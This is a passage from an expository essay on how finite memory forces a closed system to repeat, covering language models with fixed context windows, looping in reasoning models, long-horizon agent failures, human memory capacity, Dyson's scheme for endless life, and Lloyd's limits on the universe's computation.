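If the learner had the 1,000 equations in a book, it could solve them with much less memory. Douglas Wiedemann's 1986 method reads through the equations a few thousand times and needs memory roughly proportional to n instead of n².

A few passes are not enough, however. Sumegha Garg, Raz and Avishay Tal proved that a learner that goes through the same stream twice with much less than n^1.5 bits of memory still needs at least about 2^√n examples. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) strengthened this result, showing that with any fixed number of passes, the learner needs either memory of order n² or exponentially many examples.

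Researchers have since found similar trade-offs in many other problems. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), parity learning remains hard for a learner with little memory even if the hidden string contains few 1s. If some answers are wrong, the learner needs even more memory. *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) proves that if each answer is right with probability 1/2 + ε, a learner needs either memory of order n²/ε or exponentially many examples. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) finds an exponential trade-off between memory and queries in problems where an algorithm must find a point that satisfies a set of constraints. It also lists memory trade-offs in linear regression and prediction from expert advice.

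Raz proposes using the difficulty of parity learning to keep messages secret. Two people share a secret string of n bits. For every bit they send, they publicly choose a random selection of positions, and they flip the bit if the secret string has an odd number of 1s there. An eavesdropper who learns whether each earlier bit was flipped still can't predict whether the next one will be, unless the eavesdropper has at least n²/25 bits of memory or the two people use the string exponentially many times. To protect against someone with a terabyte of memory, the string would have to be about 14 million bits long, or 1.8 megabytes, and each bit sent would need a new random selection from all 14 million positions.

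## A language model with a fixed context window

The weights of most language models stay fixed after training, so only the input text changes while a model works. The model reads this text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model then picks a token and adds it to the end of the text. The context window is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that the model can read at each step. The fixed weights don't count towards B, just as the reference book in the section on notebooks doesn't, but the text does.

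Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the window holds one million. Each place in the window can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000 full contexts. Shorter contexts raise the total by only a thousandth of a percent. Recording a context takes

B = 1,000,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 million bits

or about 2.1 megabytes. If the model also trained while it worked, its weights would count too. Even a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, would add 128 billion bits.

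Programs usually save time by storing intermediate results for every token the model has read. If a program drops old tokens but keeps the results for later ones, those results still depend on the dropped tokens, so they are also part of the state. This makes B larger, but still finite.

Some programs always pick the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. This makes the model deterministic if the hardware rounds numbers the same way every time. Suppose the window also slides, dropping the oldest token whenever a new one needs its place. If nothing enters from outside, the model must then stop or start repeating itself within about 10^5,000,000 tokens.

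### A random walk through contexts

Most programs that run language models pick the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If the random numbers come from a program like the Mersenne Twister, its state adds about 0.1% to B and the bound still applies. If they come from a physical source of randomness, the model is a coin-flipping machine with a very large number of states.

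*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model with a fixed context window as a Markov chain, a system whose next-state probabilities depend only on its present state. Each state is a context. Each move adds one token to the end of the context and, if the window is full, drops the first token. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 possible moves. Its training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens, so it can have contained only a tiny fraction of those moves.

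They prove that in the long run the model spends a fixed share of its time in each context, and that these shares don't depend on the prompt. The model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so from any full context it can reach any other by writing a window's worth of new text. For a window of K tokens, let ε be the smallest probability with which it gets from one full context to another in K steps. After n tokens, the probability of being in any given context differs from its long-run share by at most

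(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. The researchers tested this on a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 contexts. The speed depended on temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random when it is higher. At a temperature of 1, the toy model reached its long-run shares after 300 steps, and at 2 it needed only 30. At 0.2, it hadn't reached them after a million.

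For a real model, the formula guarantees very little. The probabilities of all the full contexts K steps ahead add up to 1, so the smallest is at most one divided by the number of full contexts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, ε is therefore at most 10^−5,000,000. The model would have to write more tokens than there are contexts before the formula guaranteed that it had forgotten its prompt. Zekri and colleagues illustrate the formula with an ε of one in a million, which is far too high for any real model. A model might forget its prompt much sooner than the formula guarantees, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

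In practice, a run usually ends because the model writes a token that marks the end of its answer. If the model samples from its full probability distribution, this token has some chance of appearing at every step, so the run is certain to end eventually, although it could take as long as the waiting machines in the section on coins.

### Text that only grows

In the simplest arrangement, the program keeps every token and each step adds one. The context grows with each step, so no state can recur and the repetition argument doesn't apply. But the run ends when the window is full, after at most a million tokens. Each token takes up 16.6 bits, so the model can take at most B/16.6 steps. This limit grows in proportion to memory, while the 2^B bound grows exponentially. At 100 tokens a second, the window fills in less than three hours. The prompt and any later input also take up space, which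 shortens the run.

For example, suppose the model counts in binary and writes each number after the previous one, using one token for each digit and one for the space between numbers. It reaches about 62,700 after a million tokens. A binary counter with only 16 bits can reach 65,535, because it changes its digits in place.

Karlsson and Suzui (2026), in *CSR*, prove that a robot controlled by a language model can't keep adding text forever. They argue that it should add text only at the end and leave the rest unchanged, because the program can reuse its stored intermediate results only up to the first changed token and must recalculate everything after that. With a context of 120,000 tokens and a model of 235 billion parameters, reusing the results reduced the robot's response time from 14.67 seconds to 0.56. But growing text eventually exceeds any fixed memory, so a robot that runs without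 end has to delete something.

The proposed solution is to have a second processor prepare the shortened context while the first keeps running, and then swap the two. The theorem is very simple, but it covers a case that the 2^B bound doesn't. The robot constantly receives new observations, so it isn't a closed system and need never repeat a state, yet it still runs out of space.

### How a sliding window can overwrite

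A model has to reuse its memory to run for an exponential number of steps. A sliding window lets it do this indirectly. Before a token drops out of the window, the model writes at the end either a copy, to keep the token, or a different token, to change it.

A model can run a binary counter in a window of four tokens, which hold the marker # and a three-digit binary number, lowest digit first. At each step, the model looks at only the oldest and newest tokens. If the oldest is #, the model writes #. If the oldest is a digit, the model writes the same digit again, unless it has to add one. It adds one right after writing # and whenever the previous digit produced a carry. The token c means a 0 that produced a carry. The table shows the model adding one to 3, which is written 1 1 0.

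| Tokens written | Window, oldest token first |
|---|---|
| 0 | # 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 # |
| 2 | 1 0 # c |
| 3 | 0 # c c |
| 4 | # c c 1 |

The window now holds 0 0 1, which is 4. The model can keep counting until the highest digit produces a carry, and then stop. Starting from zero, it writes 4 × 8 = 32 tokens. With n digits, the window needs n + 1 places, and the model writes (n + 1) · 2^n tokens. A window of 21 tokens therefore allows a run of 22 million tokens, whereas a run that only added text would fill the window after at most 21.

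Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that the same method works for every computation. Their theorem concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a fixed number of weights, each stored with fixed precision. With a window proportional to s, these transformers can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s, as long as s is at least the length of the input.

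One half of the proof is easy, because a Turing machine can store the tokens in the window and calculate what the transformer would write next. For the other half, in which the transformer simulates a Turing machine, Li and Wang use a machine that Emil Post described in 1936. It stores its data in a queue, removing symbols from the front and adding them at the back. The transformer's window serves as the queue, and the contents of the Turing machine's tape cycle through it. Changing one cell can take a full cycle, so t steps of the Turing machine take about t × s tokens. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang reduce this to about s^c tokens per step, where c can be as small as you like if the network has enough layers and attention heads (the components that pick out earlier tokens).

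Earlier proofs that transformers can do whatever Turing machines can do needed a window that grew with the number of steps. Li and Wang's proof needs only a window that grows with the memory used, which can be exponentially smaller than the number of steps for problems like satisfiability. But they prove only that suitable weights exist, and training might never produce them.

### Erasing finished work

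A model can also delete text directly. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to put markers around each piece of intermediate work. One marker opens the work, another separates it from its result, and a third closes the result. When the model writes the third marker, the program deletes the work and all three markers but keeps the result in the context. A piece of work can contain smaller pieces, which the program deletes first.

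The test questions asked whether a logical formula holds for every value of some variables and at least one value of the others. The model tries each value of the first variable, then each value of the second, and so on. Without deletion, the text contains every branch of this search, and its length grows exponentially with the number of variables. With deletion, it contains only the current branch and the results of finished ones. For ten variables, deletion cut the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. The model with deletion answered all the ten-variable questions correctly. The model without it got 73% right, which isn't much better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

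Yang and colleagues also prove that a transformer with this kind of deletion can simulate T steps of a Turing machine that uses memory S. The transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T, and its text never grows longer than a fixed multiple of S. This is faster than repeatedly passing the whole tape through a sliding window.

### Summaries, files and tools

Many AI agents summarise their own history. In coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the command /compact replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. The agent can then continue beyond one window, but its memory is no larger than before. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, prove that a fixed transformer that relies only on summaries is no more powerful than a Turing machine whose memory doesn't grow with the input. For instance, it can't check whether two strings are identical if the strings can be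 arbitrarily long.

A closed agent of this kind has a much lower limit than 2^B if it uses greedy decoding and summarizes its context. Suppose that whenever its window of a million tokens is full, it replaces everything with a summary of at most 1,000 tokens. There are only about 10^5,000 such summaries, and the agent writes at most a million tokens between one summary and the next. It must therefore stop or repeat itself within about 10^5,006 tokens, compared with 10^5,000,000 for the sliding window. The limit is lower because many different histories lead to the same summary.

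An agent that stores text outside the window gains memory. Cui and colleagues consider a program that keeps the input in a queue of any length. At each step, the program shows the model the front of the queue, removes the first token and adds the model's new token at the back, so the queue never grows. With this program, a model with a window of just two tokens can compute anything that a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the length of the input. Earlier work by Dale Schuurmans and others showed that if the system can add two tokens per step, the queue can grow and the system can compute anything a Turing machine can.

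Cui and colleagues argue that the program around a model affects what the system can compute more than the model itself does. They object to calling transformers Turing-complete based on proofs that let the context window grow with the input. Such proofs, including Li and Wang's, describe a series of models, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed window. It would also be a mistake to credit the model with Turing-completeness that comes from the program, since a system that can run Python code is Turing-complete whatever the model does, apart from the limits of the computer's memory.

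A real agent's files add to B, as the worker's notebook did. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10^12 bits, about 480,000 times as many as the context window. If a tool such as web search brings in new text, the agent is no longer closed.

### Loops long before the bound

Language models often repeat themselves after a few thousand tokens. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high school students. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Both had learned to reason from the outputs of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, but QwQ-32B, the model that produced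 its training examples, looped in only 4%. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

If the smaller model had copied its teacher perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra looping to errors in learning, and they reproduced one kind of error in an experiment with small transformers. The models had to find a path from a junction with five branches to a goal at the end of one of them. In the training examples, the next step from the junction was the correct branch 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't identify the correct branch spreads the 70% over all five, so each gets 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most probable step, and with greedy decoding the model takes it every time. Similarly, a model that struggles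 to identify the next step of a proof may keep restating a fact it has already established.

In another kind of loop, the model makes progress but repeats a mistake. Asked to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again several times. A higher temperature breaks up most loops, but Pipis and colleagues regard raising it as a stopgap because the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

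In coding tasks, such loops can waste much of a model's output. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and test, more than half of the runs reached the limit while the model was still reasoning, so it never wrote an answer. Of all the runs that ended this way, 94% contained a loop of at least 2,000 characters in which the same text appeared at least three times in a row. But 99% of the runs that produced an answer after more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning had no such loop. When Twist and colleagues forced the models to stop reasoning and answer after a set number of tokens, one model's score rose by almost 20 percentage points.

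Other researchers have seen the same problem. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that kept reasoning on some prompts until they filled the window, and suggests that these models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs. According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), commercial models also loop, and reasoning models repeat statements more often than other language models do.

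The models fell into these loops because each context made the same continuation likely, not because they ran out of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a window of 32,000 tokens has 10^160,000 possible contexts, and even a random rule with that many states would typically run for about 10^80,000 steps before repeating one. The text was still growing, so the models were never in the same state twice. With a sliding window, a loop in the text can become a loop in the sense of the proof. Once repetitions of the passage fill the whole window, the context is identical after each one, and a model using greedy decoding can never leave the loop.

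### Whether chance can end a loop

A model that samples its tokens has some chance of leaving a loop at each step. But this chance usually shrinks, since the model grows more confident in a passage the more often it has appeared. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show how to calculate whether the loop will end. If Q_j is the probability that the model completes repetition j, then the loop lasts from repetition k through the next m repetitions with probability

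Q_k × Q_(k+1) × … × Q_(k+m−1)

If a model's chance of leaving a loop is 1/4 in the first repetition, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, it has an even chance of never leaving, even though it could leave in any repetition. The chance can keep shrinking this way only if the context grows forever. With a sliding window, it stops shrinking once the loop has filled the window, so a model that samples from its full probability distribution eventually leaves.

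Many programs don't sample from the full probabilities. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs to reach a total probability such as 90%. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only candidate left, and the model cannot leave the loop at that step. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on passages repeated up to 200 times. With a 90% threshold, the models could not leave the loop during the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the test, compared with none when sampling from the full probabilities.

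Programs can also penalize repeated tokens to make them less likely. If the penalty has a maximum, a model that gives the repeated tokens a high enough probability can stay in the loop anyway. Chen and Wang found this weakness in DRY, a popular penalty on repeated text. DRY stops matching text at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so the penalty stays small in lists and data records, where these characters are common. They added a second penalty that grows with the number of repetitions. In 1,800 attempts to write structured text, the number of loops that ran until the length limit fell from 150 to zero. To apply the second penalty, the program has to count repetitions, and it counts them over the last 4,096 tokens.

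### Why agents fail on long tasks

The studies of loops mostly cover small models that answer one question at a time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers stronger models on tasks with many steps, using more than 3,100 runs by variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened the tasks by adding steps or combining several tasks. Success rates held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply, after very few additions for websites and robots and later for operating systems and databases.

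The researchers used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. Four of these cover mistakes made while carrying out a task, such as misreading an instruction, planning badly or building on an earlier error. They accounted for 72.5% of the failures. The remaining 27.5% combine three categories:

- memory limits, where the agent no longer has information that it needs
- forgetting, where the information is still in the context but the agent ignores it
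- false assumptions

In one example, an agent exceeded its context window while scrolling through a long list of contributors to a software project and lost the earlier figures. In an example of forgetting, an agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones and later put a refurbished one in the basket.

Only the first category is a shortage of memory in the sense of B, so its share must be below 27.5%. More memory would not have helped the agent in the shop, which still had the instruction. But Wang and colleagues report that memory limits and forgetting matter more as tasks get longer, so the overall share may understate their effect on the longest tasks. The classification is also uncertain. Two experts who classified the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's score with one expert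 was 0.84.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) is an earlier test with a similar result. Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business, with more than 20 million tokens per run. Every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. The researchers found no clear correlation between these failures and when the context window filled, which suggests that memory limits weren't the cause. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that an agent breaks down as soon as its window is full. It is weaker evidence against memory problems in general, because an agent may not need a piece of information until long after it has dropped out of the window.

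The cause may also lie in the program around the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that this program often limits how long a task an agent can complete. A model with a short window can finish a long task if the program stores the right information and returns it when needed. Without that storage, even a model with a huge window may start every session with no record of the last. They consider it an open question how much of an agent's success on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the program.

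Wang and colleagues also describe failures of real agents that had plenty of storage. Two agents passed messages back and forth indefinitely because neither checked whether the exchange should end. In another case, agents with no record of how much they had stored kept saving large email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working.

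## People with unlimited lifespans in a finite universe

The LessWrong commenter who applied the 2^B bound to people assumed that they live forever. People who die run out of time long before they run out of states, so the bound makes no difference to them. Suppose you live for 80 years and take 100 steps a second, roughly the rate at which a busy nerve cell fires. You take about 2.5 × 10^11 steps, and a 38-bit counter, which fits in five bytes, could give each one a different number. Memory would be the tighter limit only if you had fewer than 38 bits.

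Dividing your life into shorter steps doesn't greatly change this. The Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds, is so short that physicists expect their current theories to fail at that scale. If each step took one Planck time, 175 bits would still be enough to number every step of an 80-year life.

### How much memory a person has

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used the rate at which people learn to estimate how much they remember. In experiments, people read texts or looked at pictures and then took tests on them. They seemed to retain one or two bits a second. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this came to about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The estimate covers what people have learned and can still show in a test, which may be much less than the brain could hold.

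More recent estimates start from synapses, the junctions that pass signals between nerve cells. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and others measured synapses in a small piece of a rat's brain and concluded that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Larger synapses are stronger, so a synapse could store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. The human brain has at least 10^14 synapses. If they are like the rat's and can vary independently, they could hold about 5 × 10^14 bits. Nobody knows how much of this capacity people use for memories.

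B must cover everything that affects what the brain does next, including which cells are firing and the chemicals around them, so neither figure is B. Entropy gives an upper limit. Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the number of bits a physical system can hold is at most its entropy divided by k · ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For water at body temperature with about the mass of a brain (1.4 kilograms), the limit is roughly 6 × 10^26 bits. Most of these bits describe movements of molecules that probably don't affect what a person thinks or does.

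The table shows how long a closed deterministic person could go without repeating a state under each estimate.

| What the estimate counts | Bits | Years before a repeat, at 100 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Learned information that tests detect | 10^9 | 10^(3 × 10^8) |
| Synapse sizes | 5 × 10^14 | 10^(1.5 × 10^14) |
| Arrangements of molecules | 6 × 10^26 | 10^(1.8 × 10^26) |

It hardly matters whether these numbers are in years or seconds, because switching units changes an exponent of at least 300 million by only seven or eight.

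Real people, however, don't meet the conditions of the proof. The brain isn't closed, because the senses keep bringing in new information. It may not have discrete states either. Nerve cells fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but the timing of the pulses and the cells' voltages vary continuously. Synapses also often fail to pass on a signal, apparently at random, so the brain may be probabilistic rather than deterministic.

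A continuous system doesn't have unlimited memory if it is noisy. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015), in *Space-Bounded Church-Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems*, define the memory of a closed system as the most information it can carry from one step to the next:

M = max I(X_t ; X_{t+1})

Here X_t is the state at step t, and I is the number of bits that one state gives about the next. The maximum is over all steps and all ways of choosing X_t at random. If a system has N states, M can't be more than log₂ N. If noise spreads the position of a needle on a round dial evenly over a thousandth of the dial at every step, the needle can carry only log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, from one step to the next, even though it has infinitely many positions.

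Braverman and his colleagues propose that, even with unlimited time, a system with s bits of memory in this sense can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with memory polynomial in s. They call this the space-bounded Church-Turing thesis. The original Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a physical device can.

Braverman and colleagues offer the new thesis as a postulate, but they have proved it for some kinds of system. Mathematicians have constructed simple continuous systems whose long-run behaviour no program can calculate. These constructions depend on infinitely fine detail, which noise destroys. Braverman and colleagues prove that a program can calculate the long-run behaviour of a system that stays within a bounded space (a compact one, in mathematical terms) and has a small amount of random noise. They expect the thesis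 to hold for quantum computers too, because quantum computers with polynomial memory can't solve more problems than ordinary ones.

If the thesis is right, being continuous does not give an immortal brain of fixed size unlimited computing power. The brain could follow a different path each time it left a state, but without new input or more memory it would have only a limited number of distinguishable states.

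### Living forever on finite energy

An immortal person also needs energy. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to continue forever on a finite supply. He assumed that the universe would keep expanding and cooling, and that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material. Minds could then move from flesh and blood to a material that works in extreme cold.

Dyson supposed that a mind at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. The number of moments it experiences is then

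u = f ∫ T dt

where T is its temperature in kelvins and the constant f is 1/300, so that a moment lasts one second at 300 K, close to body temperature. The heat it produces per moment is also proportional to T. At half the temperature, a mind therefore lives half as many moments per second and produces a quarter as much heat per second. If it keeps cooling at the right rate, the number of moments can grow without limit while the total energy stays finite.

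But below a certain temperature, a mind would produce more heat than it could lose, because the heat it produces falls as T² while the most it can radiate falls as T³. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind would be active for a shrinking fraction of the time but would radiate heat all the time.

Suppose the temperature falls as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe, and the active fraction falls in the same proportion. The totals then grow as

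moments lived ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt

energy used ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt

The first integral is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the second is finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8, which meets both conditions. The number of moments then grows as the fourth root of time, so it doubles each time the elapsed time grows 16-fold. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the sun gives off in eight hours.

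Dyson considered it "highly unsatisfactory" to be immortal with a finite memory, because people would eventually have to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experiences. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms can't grow without limit, so he suggested analog records, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, people could measure the angle ever more precisely, and the number of digits would grow with the logarithm of time.

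Even this slow growth can be enough to avoid the 2^B bound. To be in a different state at each of n moments, a person needs at least log₂ n bits. In Dyson's plan, n doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times as old, so the person needs only one more bit each time. A memory made of enough such angles would gain bits at least that fast.

### Krauss and Starkman's reply

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that Dyson's plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. They calculated that matter and radiation thin out too quickly for a civilisation to collect more than a finite amount, so its energy and memory are both finite.

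Krauss and Starkman derive a version of the repetition argument from the finite memory. A computer that runs very slowly, stays in contact with a source of heat and never erases anything can in principle work without wasting energy, so it might perform infinitely many computations on a finite supply of energy. But with finite memory, only finitely many of those computations can be different. To start something new, the computer has to erase something old, and erasing produces heat. They concede that a mind might exist forever by reshuffling the same data, but they don't think it makes sense to call that life.

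They also object to hibernation, because the sleepers need an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and any clock made of a finite number of particles eventually breaks. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will wake up to repair it.

Their last argument comes from quantum mechanics. A computer that gives off heat ends up in a lower energy state than before. To do this infinitely often, it would need an infinite series of lower and lower energy states. A finite system doesn't have one, so the computer eventually reaches its lowest energy state and stops.

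Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that they were right if life is digital and he was right if it is analog. He imagined a living cloud of dust grains, borrowed from a novel by Fred Hoyle, that communicates by electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the cloud's diameter to the power 3/2, so the cloud gains 1.5 bits per grain each time its diameter doubles. According to Dyson, nobody knows whether human brains are analog or digital, and they may be partly both.

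The 2^B bound for the cloud's original size no longer applies, mainly because the cloud grows, like the computer in the section on notebooks whose owner keeps adding memory. An analog device of fixed size with a fixed amount of noise has finite memory by Braverman's definition, just like a digital one.

### What accelerating expansion changes

In 1998, astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, which gives empty space a fixed density of energy. Krauss and Starkman calculated that, with such a constant, light reaching Earth from galaxies outside our local supercluster would be stretched by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. After a little over two trillion years, nobody here could detect those galaxies, and people could never reach most of the matter in the universe.

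A cosmological constant also sets a minimum temperature, about 2 × 10^−30 K for the measured expansion, because it fills space with faint radiation that never cools. A mind can't stay colder than that without spending energy on refrigeration, so each moment requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only finitely many moments. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself for the conclusion that his plan fails if the acceleration continues.

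The number of moments could still be infinite if the acceleration has a different cause. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), Freese and Kinney considered forms of energy that become less dense as space expands, so that the minimum temperature also falls. If the ratio of the energy's pressure to its density is constant and above −1, the value for a cosmological constant, the temperature falls in proportion to 1/t, which is faster than Dyson's plan requires.

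But a finite system could still store only finitely many memories, because the material for more would have receded out of reach. Freese and Kinney conclude that life may be immortal but every individual is mortal. They answer the argument from quantum mechanics by suggesting that new lower-energy states keep becoming available as the observable region grows. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed memory, since more available states could mean more room for memories. They call the suggestion speculative and aren't sure that such a system counts as finite.

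In 2025, the DESI survey of galaxies reported evidence that the energy behind the acceleration is weakening, although the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Even with a cosmological constant, Krauss and Starkman put the limits on how long life could last at more than 10^50 to 10^100 years.

### Must an immortal repeat their life?

An immortal person's memory would fill up long before any state had to recur. If they stored two bits a second continuously, a memory of 5 × 10^14 bits would fill up in about eight million years. After that, they would have to forget something to learn anything new. They could keep having new experiences for far longer, but they would remember only a small part of them.

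In *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses immortal life in a closed system whose states recur. The immortal's memories are part of the state that recurs, so they would have the same experiences again and again without knowing it. Schwitzgebel argues that opening the system to the outside helps only if it keeps expanding or keeps meeting new things, and he asks whether endless forgetful repetition is what people want from immortality.

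Perry (2004) does not consider an endless life of repeating experiences to be immortality. He compares it to the old idea of an Eternal Return, in which history repeats itself forever. In his view, a person with finitely many experiences has had only a finite life, however often those experiences recur. He thinks a true immortal must keep growing and be able to recall more and more of the past.

Some philosophers have doubted that an endless life would be worth living even if memory never ran out. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an immortal person would eventually get bored unless their character kept changing, in which case they might no longer be the same person in any sense that mattered to them. Either could happen after a few centuries, when almost all of the person's possible states are still unused.

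Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in *Fun Theory* that an infinite amount of fun needs an infinite amount of novelty. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube is fun, but once you know how, solving another scrambled cube is much less fun, even if you have never seen that arrangement. In *Complex Novelty*, he adds that learning lets a mind take on harder problems, and that a larger brain could understand things a smaller one can't. Many different states can contain the same lesson, so a mind needs more than unused states to keep having fun.

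*Re: Living Forever*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, estimates that a brain with a few times human capacity could run a trillion times faster for the present age of the universe without running out of fun. At 100 steps per second of experience, such a life would take about 4 × 10^31 steps, which a 106-bit counter could number. The 2^B bound therefore wouldn't rule out a life of that length, but it doesn't measure how many of the steps would be fun.

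The post also claims that a mind whose size grew only logarithmically would never run out of new things to enjoy. Logarithmic growth is fast enough to prevent forced repetition, as in Dyson's plan. But the mind could use all its new memory as a calendar and relive the same day forever without repeating a state, because the date would always be different. To support the post's claim, we would also need to know how the number of interesting problems grows with the size of a mind.

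Infinite time doesn't guarantee that any state will recur if the number of states is infinite. A mathematician commenting in the forum discussion *On immortality* gives the example of a particle that moves along an endless line one unit at a time, going one way with probability 9/10 and the other way with probability 1/10. It has a one in five chance of ever returning to its starting point. If the line were replaced with a finite ring, the particle would return infinitely often.

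### The universe as a closed system

A person can add to their memory with notebooks, computers and eventually whole galaxies, but these are all part of the universe. If nothing exists outside the universe, it is the largest closed system.

Lloyd calculated how many operations it can have performed since the Big Bang. By a theorem in quantum mechanics, a system with energy E above its lowest possible level can change to a fully distinguishable state at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to all the matter within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. If t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, the total number of operations is about

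(t/t_P)²

or roughly 10^120. The number grows with the square of the age because more matter comes into view as time passes. Lloyd also estimated that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits in matter and radiation, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. The second figure is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

Since 2^399 is slightly more than 10^120, no machine with 399 or more bits of memory (about 50 bytes) could have passed through all its states since the Big Bang, even if it used all the matter in the observable universe. Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 operations is accurate only to about a factor of ten either way. Using an age of 13.8 billion years in the formula gives 6 × 10^121 operations and 405 bits. Lloyd's generous estimate for all the computers built by about 2001 is 2 × 10^31 operations, too few to take a 105-bit counter through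 all its states.

These figures cover only the past. The table shows how some estimates that include the future would change them.

| Estimate | Operations | Bits that make it impossible to pass through every state |
|---|---|---|
| Useful computations people might get from the universe | 10^100 | 333 |
| Lloyd's limit for the past | 10^120 | 399 |
| Lloyd's average rate, kept up for 10^100 years | 10^210 | 698 |
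| Lloyd's formula for a universe 10^100 years old | 3 × 10^301 | 1,002 |

The first estimate, from Yudkowsky's *Unphysically large finite computer* (2016), is lower than Lloyd's because it counts only computations that people could arrange and use. The third assumes that the energy within reach stays constant, and the fourth assumes that more matter keeps coming into view, which a cosmological constant would prevent. Both are far too high because usable energy would run out first, but even 1,002 bits is only about 125 bytes.

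The universe also limits how much memory a single computer can have. In *PHYS771 Lecture 20*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that the number of bits in a region can't exceed about a quarter of its surface area, measured in units of the Planck length squared. If you kept enlarging a solid block of memory, it would eventually collapse into a black hole. You could avoid this by laying the memory out in a long line, but with a cosmological constant, the far end would recede until you could no longer read it. This limits any computation to about 10^122 bits. By the 2^B bound, a closed deterministic computer of that size could run for 10^(3 × 10^121) steps, but it would run out of energy long before it had gone through all its states.

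### Whether the universe must repeat

In 1890, Henri Poincaré proved a theorem that extends the repetition argument to some continuous systems. If a system is isolated, its possible states fill a finite volume, and its rule preserves the volume of any set of states as they move, then from almost every starting state the system will return as close as you like to that state, infinitely often.

The proof uses a form of the pigeonhole principle. We follow a small region of states around the starting state, step by step. The region moves and changes shape but keeps the same volume. If it never overlapped any of its earlier positions, the volumes would add up to infinity, which is impossible in a finite space. So for some i < j, the region after j steps must overlap the region after i steps. Tracing both back i steps shows that the region after j − i steps overlaps the original one, so some of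 the states that started in the region have returned to it.

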